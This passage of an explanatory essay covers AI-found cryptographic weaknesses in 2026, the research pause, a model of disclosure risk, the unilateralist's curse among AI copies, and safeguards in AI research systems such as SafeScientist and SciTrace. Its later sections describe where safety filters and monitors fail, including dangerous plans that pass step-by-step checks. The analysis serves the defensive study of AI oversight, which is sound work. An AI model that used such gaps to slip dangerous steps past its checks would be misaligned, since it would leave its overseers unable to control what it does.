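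Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the cryptography libraries of the programming language Go, found the lattice papers reassuring (*What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, 2026). He reasoned that AI companies were evidently examining the post-quantum standards, and that this theoretical attack was the best they had found. That argument works only if companies publish their best attacks, and the government's warning was about discoveries they had not published. The companies' later assurance that the new standards are unaffected is stronger evidence, but outsiders cannot check it.

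### How experts read the government's warning

The timing confused people. Matishak and Martin wrote on 2 December that it was unclear whether the agencies were referring to the lattice papers, and the companies did not publicly rule this out until three days later. NIST's statement did little to help. It expressed confidence in the post-quantum standards, but Soghoian observes that this apparently referred only to Anthropic's published research, and that NIST did not mention the private disclosures.

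Reuters could not reconcile the government's two documents, and the agencies did not answer its questions. Robinson suggests that a threat can be serious for secrets that must be kept for decades without being immediate or widespread. Valsorda suggested that the threat might instead be immediate but limited to a few organisations with enough money to carry out the attack, and become widespread only if the attack improved. An online shop with few long-term secrets could take its time under Robinson's reading, but under Valsorda's it might still need to hurry in case the attack became cheaper.

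Experts tried to infer the secret from the NSA's choice of words, much as Flerov had drawn conclusions from missing physics papers. The NSA had listed methods for operators to look for. Valsorda published his reading of the list the same day, concluding that one widely used group of elliptic-curve methods was probably broken or much weaker than people had thought, and that the attack might not need a quantum computer. The NSA has not confirmed this. The listed methods already lacked approval for national security systems, so the agency might have been restating an existing policy.

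Bellovin drew a similar conclusion about some elliptic curves. He also noticed that the NSA still accepted RSA, which suggested to him that AI had made no progress on factoring. But he pointed out that the same advice would also make sense if AI had proved factoring to be hard. The two explanations have very different consequences, and the guidance doesn't show which is right.

Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, had been briefed but could not share all the details. He told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected, a broader warning than the NSA's. According to *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (Shostack, 2026), Prince then retreated to advising people to follow the NSA's guidelines. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the documents and called the matter a strategic priority, not an emergency.

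Bellovin thought readers should also consider whose secrets were at stake. The NSA wants to protect some information for 75 years or more, while he would not much mind if someone read his Amazon purchase history in 75 years. This argument is reassuring about stored messages but less so about digital signatures, which computers use to check that a website or software update is genuine, because someone who could forge a signature could do damage immediately.

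Soghoian believes that the cryptographers who know the details have promised to keep them secret and could lose access to further information if they speak. The public therefore had only guesses from people who had not been briefed and hints from people who had. If the guesses are right, the government kept the method of attack secret, but the public still worked out which systems it targets. If they are wrong, some organisations will hurry to replace sound systems while leaving weak ones in place.

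### Falling markets and earlier deadlines

Bitcoin had fallen to a two-year low by 3 December, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Prince*. Most cryptocurrency wallets depend on elliptic-curve cryptography, so investors had reason to worry. Shares in cybersecurity companies rose. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, note that investors had other reasons to be nervous. Rumours had spread that AI was close to settling P versus NP, a 55-year-old question about whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answer they can quickly check, and Anthropic's lattice papers had come out that Monday. The government's warning probably contributed to the fall, but nobody has separated its effect from those of the rumours and the papers.

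The warning also led some organisations to set earlier deadlines. *Post-quantum deadlines scatter from 2027 to 2035* (Robinson, 2026) compares these with the older government schedules.

| Organisation | What it plans or requires | Deadline | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Chrome stops trusting one common type of key that vouches for websites | 15 March 2027 | 3 December 2026 |
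| Anthropic and OpenAI | Their own systems use post-quantum cryptography, critical ones sooner | First half of 2027 | 5 December 2026 |
| US government | Its most important systems use post-quantum methods | 2030 for exchanging keys, 2031 for signatures | June 2026 |
| NIST | Its standards no longer allow the older public-key methods | After 2035, now under review | Before the warning |

Anthropic and OpenAI previously planned to finish several years from now. Google's deadline requires affected websites to get a new certificate, not necessarily a post-quantum one. These are plans, so it is too early to say how much safer the warning has made anyone. Still, the companies that know most about the findings chose dates years ahead of the government's schedule, which suggests they take the problem seriously.

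Soghoian worries that rushed changes to encryption could take important systems offline. He cites a recent failure at the Federal Aviation Administration as an example of the havoc that network changes can cause. He compares the situation to the Y2K upgrades that companies made before 2000, but without the years of planning and testing. Naming the vulnerable methods would let organisations fix those first. With only a general warning, they have to work through everything that might be affected.

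### The pause in AI cryptography research

On 6 December Reuters reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. The story, which Geo News carried as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), relies on two unnamed people familiar with the matter. One of them said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October. Google's work nearly stopped in November. The NSA, Google and Anthropic did not respond to Reuters, and OpenAI pointed to the joint statement, which does not mention a pause.

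Soghoian describes the pause as a shutdown the NSA imposed, whereas Reuters reported a request. The difference may not matter much in practice, because a company that needs the government's goodwill to release its next model may find a request hard to refuse. VandeHei writes that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows and sometimes slows them down, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several.

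The NSA is also considering rules for future work, and has shown its proposals to the companies. According to Reuters, people in the AI industry might need US security clearances to do sensitive cryptography research. The NSA might get to see any significant findings in AI-backed code-breaking first. Companies might also have to limit commercial users' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms. Reuters could not establish whether these would become formal requirements, how widely they would apply or who would enforce them.

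A first look could delay publication but need not stop anyone from doing research, while clearances would restrict who can do it. American AI companies employ many foreign experts, so the companies would have to seek exemptions or reserve important projects for American staff. One of Reuters' sources said some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work if the government classified it.

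### Theft and time

Supporters of the pause argue that a discovery can't be stolen if nobody has made it. AI companies are largely responsible for their own security, and China would have a strong reason to target them if they had a way to read other countries' secrets. The argument is strongest if the companies have a promising direction but no finished attack, because stopping early would prevent the most useful part from being developed.

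The protection is limited, however. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* that a spy could steal an AI model instead and use it to continue the search. The companies are still training better models, which will make breaking encryption easier whether or not anyone is working on it. He also warns that if the leading companies later resumed the work, they might break encryption very quickly because their models would have improved.

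The pause could also give organisations time to switch to the new standards. Mowshowitz estimates that it gives them between a few months and a year or two, depending on how far other developers lag behind. One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models are 90 days behind American ones. The investor Nic Carter, whom Mowshowitz quotes, puts the lag at six to nine months, while Mowshowitz thinks it is closer to 12.

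If Chinese developers are 90 days behind, Anthropic's pause of nearly two months has already covered about two-thirds of that time. If they are 12 months behind, counting from October 2026, they would catch up in October 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to have replaced their own systems by then, but the US government's deadlines fall in 2030 and 2031. On any of these estimates, the pause can help organisations that move quickly but cannot protect those that keep to the older schedules. The estimates are also of general ability, and a Chinese laboratory might take longer to find the weaknesses because it was not looking for them, though the public warning gave it a reason to start.

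On a podcast, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defended the government's role. He said that anyone designing a new cipher has to look for ways to break it, and that those attacks probably also work on older ciphers. Research meant to protect people can therefore produce the attacks the government wants to control. Altman concluded that the government was right to decide how the work proceeds and "who sees what when". Mowshowitz also thinks the government is best placed to decide, though he has doubts about what the pause will achieve.

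### The case for continuing the research

Shafi Goldwasser, who shared the 2012 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, accepts that researchers should sometimes delay disclosing weaknesses. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that this does not justify delaying the search for them. People can trust a cipher only if experts have tried hard to break it, and rivals may find the same weaknesses whether or not American companies keep looking. Goldwasser has a commercial interest in the subject because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument does not depend on that interest.

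Goldwasser's position is compatible with much of what the companies did in 2026. They kept their methods secret, told the government and gave the public a general warning. She would object to the pause in their research. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her article in their joint statement and endorsed the view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries. According to Reuters, their own research was on hold when they published the statement, which Reuters described as a hint of tension behind the scenes.

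Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that the NSA's effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research that American ones could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. Mowshowitz replies that governments have restricted some mathematical work for decades, and that a ban can largely succeed in practice. They are partly talking about different things, since the US government can probably stop three American companies from doing a particular kind of research but has no comparable power over laboratories in China.

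In *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, published by the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, Castro (2026) argues that restrictions would leave Americans more exposed because fewer people would be finding flaws. He uses two older disputes to question whether the government should be in charge. In one, the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper Chip in 1993, an encryption device to which the government would hold spare keys. The computer scientist Matt Blaze, an outsider, found a serious flaw that the government's experts had missed, and the administration eventually dropped the plan. A clearance requirement might prevent outsiders from catching such mistakes.

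The second dispute is about trust in the NSA. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 revealed that the agency had secretly tried to weaken cryptography, including by influencing a NIST standard that NIST later withdrew. Under the proposed rules, the NSA could be the first to learn of each new weakness that AI finds. It could use that knowledge to warn the public sooner, as it did on 2 December, earlier than even the companies had expected. It could also use it to read foreign messages for as long as nobody else knew. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses before the companies reported them, which only people with access to classified information can answer.

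## When withholding an idea reduces risk

The dispute over AI cryptography research is partly about whether anyone else would find the same weaknesses. Secrecy mostly hurts defenders if rivals would find them anyway, but if they wouldn't, publication could cause the attacks it was meant to prevent. A short calculation shows how the probability that someone else finds the weaknesses interacts with the other relevant probabilities.

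### A model of disclosure

Someone deciding whether to publish a dangerous idea can start by estimating five quantities:

- p, the chance that the idea is right
- b, the chance that a harmful actor finds it anyway
- d, the amount that disclosure adds to that chance
- H, the harm if a harmful actor has the idea and it is right
- r, the share of the harm that disclosure lets defenders prevent

Withholding the idea results in an expected harm of p × b × H. Disclosing it raises the probability that harmful actors have it by d but lets defenders prevent a fraction r of the damage, so the expected harm is p × (b + d) × (1 − r) × H.

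In an invented example, an idea has a 2% chance of being right and could be used to kill 100,000 people. Disclosing it would raise the chance that a harmful actor has it by one percentage point, but would also let defenders prevent half the deaths. The better choice then depends on how likely a harmful actor is to have the idea without disclosure.

| Chance a harmful actor finds it anyway (b) | Expected deaths if withheld | Expected deaths if disclosed |
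|---|---:|---:|
| 0.5% | 10 | 15 |
| 1% | 20 | 20 |
| 2% | 40 | 30 |

When b is 0.5%, disclosure triples the chance that a harmful actor has the idea, and this increase outweighs the defenders' gain. Disclosure raises that chance by only half when b is 2%, which is less than enough to offset the defenders' gain.

The two options are equal when b = d × (1 − r) / r. Neither p nor H appears in this formula because they multiply both sides. When Fermi and Szilard argued in 1939 about whether a 10% chance was remote, they were arguing about p. In this model, p affects how much is at stake but not whether publishing makes things worse. That depends on whether German physicists would make the same discovery on their own and whether anyone could defend against a bomb.

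The break-even value of b depends heavily on the share of the harm that defenders can prevent. With d still at one percentage point, it is 9% if they can prevent a tenth of the harm, and about 0.1% if they can prevent nine-tenths. If they can't prevent any, disclosure never reduces the harm.

The model leaves out timing. Defenders can do much more if they hear about a weakness a month before attackers than if they hear on the same day, and b grows the longer a secret must be kept.

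It also leaves out partial disclosure. Suppose telling only the manufacturers adds 0.1 percentage points to b instead of a full point, and lets them prevent 40% of the harm. When b is 0.5%, that leaves about 7 expected deaths, fewer than under either silence or publication.

Finally, an idea can have benefits unrelated to defence. If publishing it would also lead to a medicine that saves ten lives on average, disclosure is better even when b is 0.5%, with a net loss of 5 lives compared with 10 if the idea is withheld. The size of the danger now matters, because saving ten lives would not outweigh the added risk if the idea could kill a million people.

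### Why disclosure works better for software than for viruses

In February 2019 OpenAI held back the largest version of its text generator GPT-2 because people might use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics borrowed arguments from computer security, where researchers usually publish software flaws after giving the maker time to fix them. Two master's students at Brown University built and released their own version to show that an attacker could do the same.

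Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that those arguments apply to software but may not apply to other fields. For software, r and b are both high, which favours disclosure. The value of r is high because a programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. The value of b is high because software flaws are easier to find than scientific discoveries, so attackers may well find one themselves.

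Research on how to make a virus may not help anyone stop it. There is still no vaccine for HIV after decades of work. Publication makes more sense when scientists can develop a treatment in a reasonable time. A blueprint for a uranium centrifuge is an extreme case, because it helps a country build a bomb but doesn't help its neighbour defend against one.

Whether to withhold a flaw also depends on how hard it is to fix. In 2003 the computer security researcher Matt Blaze published a weakness in the master-key systems that hotels and offices use. He wrote that there was no simple, completely effective remedy short of giving up master keys. Locksmiths accused him of being irresponsible. Publishing flaws was normal in his field, but a building's locks can't be updated over the internet as software can.

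The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026 resemble software flaws, but fixing them may involve replacing cryptographic methods rather than patching them. Disclosure could therefore prevent only a small share of the harm at first, and a larger share as organisations switch to new methods. This is a reason to warn people early and publish the details later.

Shevlane and Dafoe also help explain what determines d. Publication makes the most difference to people in what they call a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to use an idea but not to discover it. A bare insight mainly helps experts who narrowly missed it, while working code helps people with much less skill. AI could shift the zone towards less skilled people. If models help more people discover an idea, those people gain less from its publication. But if models also help people carry ideas out, publication helps some who could not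 previously have used the idea.

### How often people rediscover software flaws

The US government has to estimate b when one of its agencies finds a software flaw. Officials can keep the flaw secret and use it for spying, or tell the developer, who will fix it. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) points out that secrecy is riskier if someone else is likely to find the same flaw and use it against Americans.

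In a study of more than 2,600 flaws in products such as the Chrome browser and the Android phone system, 12.7% were reported by two different parties. The rate ranged from 10.8% for Chrome to 21.9% for Android. Earlier studies had put it between 1% and 9%. In the best-known case, two teams found the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, within days of each other after it had gone unnoticed for three years.

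According to CyberScoop, RAND estimated a lower rate, with others having discovered about 5.7% of a stockpile of secret flaws after one year and 40% after 14 years. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* puts the risk of discovery by others at less than 1% for the first 90 days. The two studies' rates may differ partly because they looked at different flaws. People who report flaws to companies often search the same popular products, whereas a stockpile may contain flaws that are unusually hard to find.

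Neither study measures b directly. RAND counted flaws that became public, but critics of government secrecy worry more about foreign spies who find a flaw and tell nobody. Herr and colleagues mention one small piece of evidence on how often that happens. A group called the Shadow Brokers leaked five serious flaws that the National Security Agency had kept secret, and someone else had already found one of them. Herr and colleagues advise against reading much into a rate based on five flaws.

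Both studies also predate modern AI. Human experts have different training and habits, so one may notice what another misses. If many people search with similar models, they may all find the same things.

### Do similar AI models find the same things?

Evidence from open-ended searches suggests that different AI models often don't find the same ideas. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a test in which the security company Echo gave the same three software projects to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, a freely downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai. After removing duplicates and false alarms, Echo had 121 potential flaws. Only one was found by all three models, and 100 were found by just one model. Echo did not name the projects because the flaws still needed fixing.

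Different models find many more of the same flaws when they are told where to look. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) pointed ten cheap models at the files containing 95 flaws that their company's AI had already found. The best model found 65 of them over four attempts. In the main set-up, all ten models found the same 21 flaws and missed the same 11. Capability still matters. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) describes a similar test with six flaws linked to Anthropic's Mythos. Even when given the right file, GPT-5.5 found two, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none.

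Different search methods can also find the same flaws. Google uses both an AI system, BigSleep, and an older program that feeds software random variations of code until something breaks. In *Fuzzers vs. AI*, Groß (2026) found a 25% overlap among the specific flaws the two tools reported in Chrome's JavaScript engine. That count tends to understate the overlap, which dedicated experiments put at roughly 60%.

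Scientific hypotheses may be easier to rediscover than software flaws. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models from four developers the same published papers and asked for new hypotheses extending the work. In materials science, ten hypotheses from one model amounted to about 2.9 distinct ideas, and ten from ten different models amounted to only 3.6. In biology, the figures were 2.6 and 3.1. The measure compares the general meaning of texts, so it can miss a technical difference that decides whether an idea works.

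A hint about where to search can therefore raise b considerably. A million lines of code offer many places to start, but someone who knows the right file, or the right family of ciphers, can use a much weaker model. Even a warning without details may give attackers the hint they lacked.

Finding an idea with AI is also evidence that it was easy to find. Suppose that half of the dangerous ideas in a field are easy, each with a 40% chance of being found in any given search, and the other half are hard, each with a 2% chance. Before anyone searches, a rival has a 21% chance of finding a particular idea. Once a company has found it, the idea is probably easy, so the rival's estimated chance rises to about 38%. These figures are invented, and they assume that the rival has a comparable model and searches in the same place.

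Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in current cryptography, which is evidence of this kind. Both were testing unreleased models, so their findings suggest that b is high for anyone with models that good, but are much weaker evidence about everyone else. As other developers catch up, b will rise.

When b is 38% and d is still one percentage point, disclosure reduces the expected harm if defenders can prevent even 3% of it. But the calculation leaves out timing, which distorts the result most in this case. If rivals need a year to find an idea, withholding it gives defenders a year to prepare, provided someone tells them what to prepare for.

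### The unilateralist's curse

Even when everyone should keep an idea secret, one person can release it. Szilard's 1939 secrecy plan needed every major laboratory to cooperate, and it ended when one in Paris refused.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this problem doesn't require anyone to be selfish or reckless. Suppose several people who want what is best for everyone can each release an idea. Each estimates the net benefit of release, some too high and others too low. The person with the most favourable estimate releases the idea, so the group acts on its most optimistic member's judgement instead of its average judgement. Similarly, the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

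If releasing an idea would be a mistake and each of N independent holders has a chance q of releasing it anyway, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ. With ten holders and a 5% chance each, that is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

One of the paper's historical examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released imported rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so but hadn't. Austin reportedly thought a few rabbits "could do little harm", but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

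Keeping quiet is less valuable when other people may mistakenly publish the idea, but that does not make it wrong. In the invented example where b is 0.5%, suppose that nine other people hold the idea and each has a 5% chance of publishing it. The chance that at least one of them does is 37%. If the tenth person keeps quiet, the expected number of deaths is about 12, compared with 10 if nobody published and 15 if the tenth person did.

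Shevlane and Dafoe similarly think researchers should ignore the possibility that a colleague will publish the same work, and instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Otherwise, every researcher could use the others as an excuse to publish.

The unilateralist's curse also applies to vetoes. If any one of ten reviewers can block publication, and each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly blocking a useful idea, they will block about 40% of useful ideas. Giving more people a veto prevents dangerous releases but also suppresses more research that is harmless or beneficial.

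### Ten copies of one model

The 40% figure assumes that the holders make their mistakes independently. Ten copies of an AI model with the same instructions and information might all make the same mistake. If their judgements were identical, there would be a 5% chance that all ten released the idea and a 95% chance that none did.

| Ten holders, each with a 5% chance of error | Any one can release the idea | At least six must agree |
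|---|---:|---:|
| Independent judgement | 40% | About 3 in a million |
| Identical judgement | 5% | 5% |

AI copies that judge ideas identically are less subject to the unilateralist's curse, but they gain nothing from voting because they would all vote the same way. Ten people judging independently, by contrast, could make a wrong release very unlikely by requiring a majority. An error shared by the copies would also affect every similar idea they handled, and no copy would disagree and flag it.

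Real copies of a model tend to make similar decisions, but not always the same ones, because most language models have some randomness in their output and users give them different documents and questions. Simecek and colleagues found that a single run of a model caught, on average, only 68% of the flaws that it caught over four identical runs. Judgements about danger could vary in the same way. If a model has an independent 0.1% chance in each conversation of releasing an idea that it should withhold, the chance of at least one release over 1,000 conversations is 63%.

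Models from different companies also share many errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of φ, the judges count as k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes. For nine judges with a correlation of 0.391, that is about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation would not raise it above about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

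Voting can even be less accurate than relying on the best model. In a test described in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best model got 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. The problem may grow as models improve, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong. These tests had known answers, and nobody knows whether models share errors to the same degree when they judge whether an idea is dangerous.

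### Three remedies for the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose that well-meaning holders of an idea should make themselves less likely to act alone, and describe three ways to do it. The simplest is to share evidence and reasoning before deciding. This may resolve the disagreement, but holders may not know who else has the idea, and they may be trying to avoid telling others about it. Copies of one model gain little from discussing the same evidence, but they could gain something if each had seen different evidence, for example if one knew that the idea was already in a textbook.

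The second remedy requires no communication. Each holder assumes they are the most optimistic person in the group and so raises the standard for release, just as a sensible bidder offers less than their estimate of an item's value. In the paper's example, both the true value of a release and the errors in people's estimates have a standard deviation of 1. A lone holder should release the idea if their estimate is above zero. With two holders, each should release it only if their estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1.

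To use this remedy, a holder has to know how many independent judgements there are. An AI model that counted ten identical copies of itself as ten independent holders would be far too cautious, because they amount to one. A company would not be cautious enough if it forgot about its competitors. Kohli's result suggests that nine models from different companies might count as two or three independent judgements. However, the correction depends on the most optimistic judgement, which his measure doesn't directly describe.

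The third remedy is to let the group decide, even if some members disagree. The group could hold a vote, follow an existing law or pick one person to decide. Bostrom and colleagues note that letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias towards release, but would not protect against that person's poor judgement. They cite the pause before Asilomar as a case of scientists creating their own procedure. Countries, however, may have no common authority, and if each government makes its own rule, the most permissive government decides for everyone.

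When the holders of an idea can't vote on whether to share it, each can imagine how the others would vote. This works for people who know that they are unusually optimistic. A copy of an AI model that imagines the votes of other copies is likely to repeat its own judgement and learn nothing. Choosing a single copy to decide is no better, because it has the same blind spots. To correct a shared error, the group needs a member that reasons differently, such as a person or a substantially different AI system.

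It is also unclear who should vote. People who thought an idea was too dangerous may have stopped working on it, so a vote among those able to release it would favour release. A vote among everyone the idea might affect seems fairer, but holding one would reveal the idea.

The strongest historical objection concerns whistleblowers. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the war in Vietnam was going. Most other officials with access to the papers would probably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successful acts of defiance better than failed ones, and that a wider vote including the public might have supported Ellsberg. They also accept that the unilateralist's curse can be useful where institutions are too secretive. They model people who all want what is best for everyone, but a government agency or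 company may have its own reasons for secrecy. The public learned that the NSA had tried to weaken cryptography only because Edward Snowden acted alone.

### Choosing not to search

Withholding an idea differs from never looking for it, even though the public learns nothing either way. Someone who finds an idea can quietly prepare a defence, but someone else can also steal the idea.

Suppose a company searches in secret, theft or leaks add half a percentage point to b, and quiet repairs prevent 30% of the harm. The other invented numbers stay the same. If b is 0.5%, the expected deaths are 14 with the secret search and 10 without it. If b is 2%, they are 35 with the search and 40 without it, so searching is better. A search that could never leak would do no harm in this calculation, as with Good's ideal decision-maker.

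The case for not searching is strongest when few others could find the idea, the company can't protect it, and nobody could do much with advance notice. Mirror bacteria come close to meeting these conditions, but current cryptography doesn't, because rival developers are catching up and organisations can switch to newer methods.

Not searching for dangerous ideas leaves defenders unaware of what others may find. Mowshowitz points out that while American companies pause AI cryptography research, nobody using their models learns which cryptographic methods will fail or when. That makes it hard to choose which methods to replace first, and harder to persuade anyone to pay for replacing them. He also expects that if China discovered a weakness, it would use it quietly for espionage, so the first attacks might not reveal the weakness either.

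In a joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI said they tested their models on cryptography to learn what the models could do before releasing them, and because "finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act". A company that skipped these tests could release a model without knowing that it could break a cipher, and its customers might discover this before the company did.

Security researchers had this argument long before AI. *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* asked whether looking for flaws was worthwhile. An attacker needs only one flaw, so removing a few may make little difference if many remain. More recent evidence favours searching. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) found that discovering and fixing flaws in Chromium and Firefox made it harder for attackers to find any. Both browsers have teams that can fix flaws quickly, so the result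 may not apply to old equipment that nobody maintains.

Developers of idea generators can't avoid every dangerous idea by choosing harmless topics. A model working on a problem in number theory might find a faster way to factor large numbers, which could break widely used encryption even though nobody asked for an attack. A model looking for medicines has to learn what makes a molecule toxic.

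## Filtering dangerous hypotheses

A harmless project can lead to a dangerous idea, so developers who want to stop such ideas have to decide what to check and when. They can filter the training data, the user's goal, each hypothesis or the final output. A filter at one of these points may catch a danger that a filter at another would miss.

### Where a filter can sit

Developers can filter training data by removing documents on topics such as chemical weapons before the model learns from them. The model then cannot recall those facts, however the user asks. But idea generators are meant to work out things that nobody has written down, and Urbina and Ekins found that a program can propose known chemical weapons that were not in its training data. Filtering also protects less if the system can search the web for the missing documents. It can harm useful work too, because a model that knows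 nothing about poisons would struggle to design safe medicines.

A filter on goals can reject a request for a deadlier virus before the system generates anything, so there is no dangerous hypothesis for anyone to read or steal. It also takes little compute, because it checks one goal instead of the thousands of hypotheses that goal can lead to. But it misses users who hide their purpose, and it cannot help when a user with no harmful purpose gets a dangerous hypothesis, as when research in number theory leads to a way of breaking encryption.

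A filter on individual hypotheses could catch such an accident because it examines the idea itself. But it has only a short description to work from, and it usually can't determine whether the idea is right. It can also pass two ideas that are dangerous only in combination. Co-Scientist merges its leading hypotheses into new ones, so a filter has to check those as well.

A filter on the final output can use the most information, because the output includes the leading hypotheses, the reasons for them and the suggested experiments. But by then the system has generated the idea and may have stored it. The AI Scientist, which runs experiments, may even have tested it. Developers of such systems therefore also need to check actions, such as running a program or operating laboratory equipment, before the system carries them out.

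### Checks on goals and hypotheses in Co-Scientist

Google's Co-Scientist has checks on goals, hypotheses and output. According to Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026), the announcement of the system's wider release, the company evaluated how people might misuse it in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear research. The company then built classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) to flag unethical goals and make the system less likely to show unsafe information.

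*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026), the version of the paper published in *Nature*, places the safety check on hypotheses in the quick first review, before the system searches the literature. Its description of the fuller review that follows lists correctness, quality and novelty, but not safety.

This order could matter because search helps the reviewing agent recognise known ideas. When Gottweis and colleagues tested it on ideas already in the literature, it rated their novelty at an average of 6.14 out of 10 without search and 2.38 with search. A safety check without search may therefore be unable to tell a new danger from one that has been in textbooks for decades. It could also miss a published warning about an ingredient that looks harmless. Developers could repeat the safety check after the search, at least for the few hypotheses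 that reach the scientist.

Individual reviews are also inconsistent. The paper gives the example of a proposed drug that may not be able to reach the brain, a problem that perhaps 90% of reviews would identify. The Meta-review agent's summaries are meant to ensure that all later reviews cover it. The summaries could spread a safety concern in the same way, but only after some review had identified it.

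Neither the announcement nor the main text of the *Nature* paper reports how many harmful goals Co-Scientist rejected, or how many harmless ones it rejected by mistake. The safety details are in a supplement. Testing a system with openly harmful goals measures only how well it screens goals. It could reject all of them and still generate a dangerous hypothesis from a harmless goal.

### Safeguards at every stage

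*SafeScientist* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a system in which AI agents discuss a request, use scientific tools and write a paper, with a safeguard at each stage. A prompt monitor reads the request, and another agent watches the discussion. A detector checks how the system uses simulated laboratory tools, and a reviewer revises the paper to fit the ethics rules of leading AI conferences.

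The prompt monitor combines two filters. Llama Guard assesses the meaning and risk of each request. SafeChecker looks for suspicious patterns and labels each request pass, warning or reject. A warning means the research is risky but still worth exploring. The monitor rejects a request if either filter rejects it.

To test the system, the team built SciSafetyBench. It contains 240 high-risk research tasks in physics, chemistry, biology, materials science, information science and medicine, plus 120 tasks that involve 30 simulated tools. The research tasks fall into four equal groups: openly malicious requests, requests that hide a harmful purpose, well-meant requests that could have bad consequences, and work that is hazardous to carry out. AI models drafted the tasks from published sources, and experts checked them. The well-meant requests come closest to the problem of a harmless goal, but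 the experts kept only tasks where they could already see a risk.

The prompt monitor rejected about 87% of the tasks as written, compared with 79% for Llama Guard alone and 84% for SafeChecker alone. All 240 tasks are risky, so a filter that rejected every request would have scored 100%.

The main comparison with other systems used only 20 biology tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-4o rated the safety of each result on a five-point scale. Agent Laboratory is another automated research system.

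| System | Tasks rejected | Average safety score |
|---|---:|---:|
| The AI Scientist | 0% | 2.45 |
| Agent Laboratory | 15% | 2.45 |
| SafeScientist without its prompt monitor | 0% | 3.30 |
| SafeScientist with SafeChecker | 90% | 4.83 |

The team gave every rejection the top score of 5. Since 18 of the 20 tasks were rejected, the average of 4.83 means the two remaining papers averaged about 3.3, the same as without the prompt monitor. The whole improvement from 3.30 to 4.83 therefore came from rejecting tasks. The finding that quality did not suffer is based on only those two papers.

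Zhu and colleagues report that safety improved by about 35% overall, but they don't name the measure. The figure matches the rise from 2.45 to 3.30, which the other safeguards achieved without rejecting anything. This is encouraging because it suggests that a system can steer risky research in a safer direction instead of blocking it, though one model's scores on 20 tasks are weak evidence.

Results for the other safeguards are mixed. In tasks from all six fields, revised papers scored 44.4% higher on ethics than the drafts, though following a conference's ethics rules is different from noticing that an idea is dangerous. When users had no bad intentions, the tool detector raised the share of safe tool use only from 43.3% to 50%. The team also reports scores for the agent that watches the discussion, but describes the values as placeholders in the table's caption.

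SafeScientist's safeguards do not share their findings, so the agents that plan the experiment do not receive warnings from the prompt monitor. *SciTrace* (Swaminathan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) extends the system to pass such warnings to later stages. At each stage, a model rates the risk on a five-level scale, and SciTrace keeps the highest rating so far. Certain pairs of concerns raise that rating by one level.

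SciTrace also checks the whole sequence of steps before it uses a tool. A filter that checks one step at a time can miss a dangerous plan if each step looks harmless on its own. Similarly, a burglar might ask a locksmith about a lock, a neighbour about a family's holiday and a shop about drills without giving any of them much reason to worry.

SciTrace raised the share of safe tool use on SciSafetyBench by an average of 14.3 percentage points over SafeScientist across four language models. In tests with one of those models, SafeScientist approved every step of 80 tasks that GPT-4o judged unsafe as a whole. SciTrace caught 63 of them. It did worst in information science, where it caught 9 of 14.

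Swaminathan and colleagues also tested the two additions separately. Most of the gain in safe tool use came from checking the whole sequence, which alone raised the rate from 78.1% to 89.7%. Carrying warnings forward alone raised it only to 79.2%, and the two together raised it to 92.5%.

When SciTrace flags a step, it tries to suggest a safer one. In one biology task, it proposed continuing with a harmless organism. Its rate of outright refusals was 5.9 percentage points higher than SafeScientist's, and its rate of safe redirections was 12.2 points higher. Redirection could preserve some of the value of a project that a simple filter would end.

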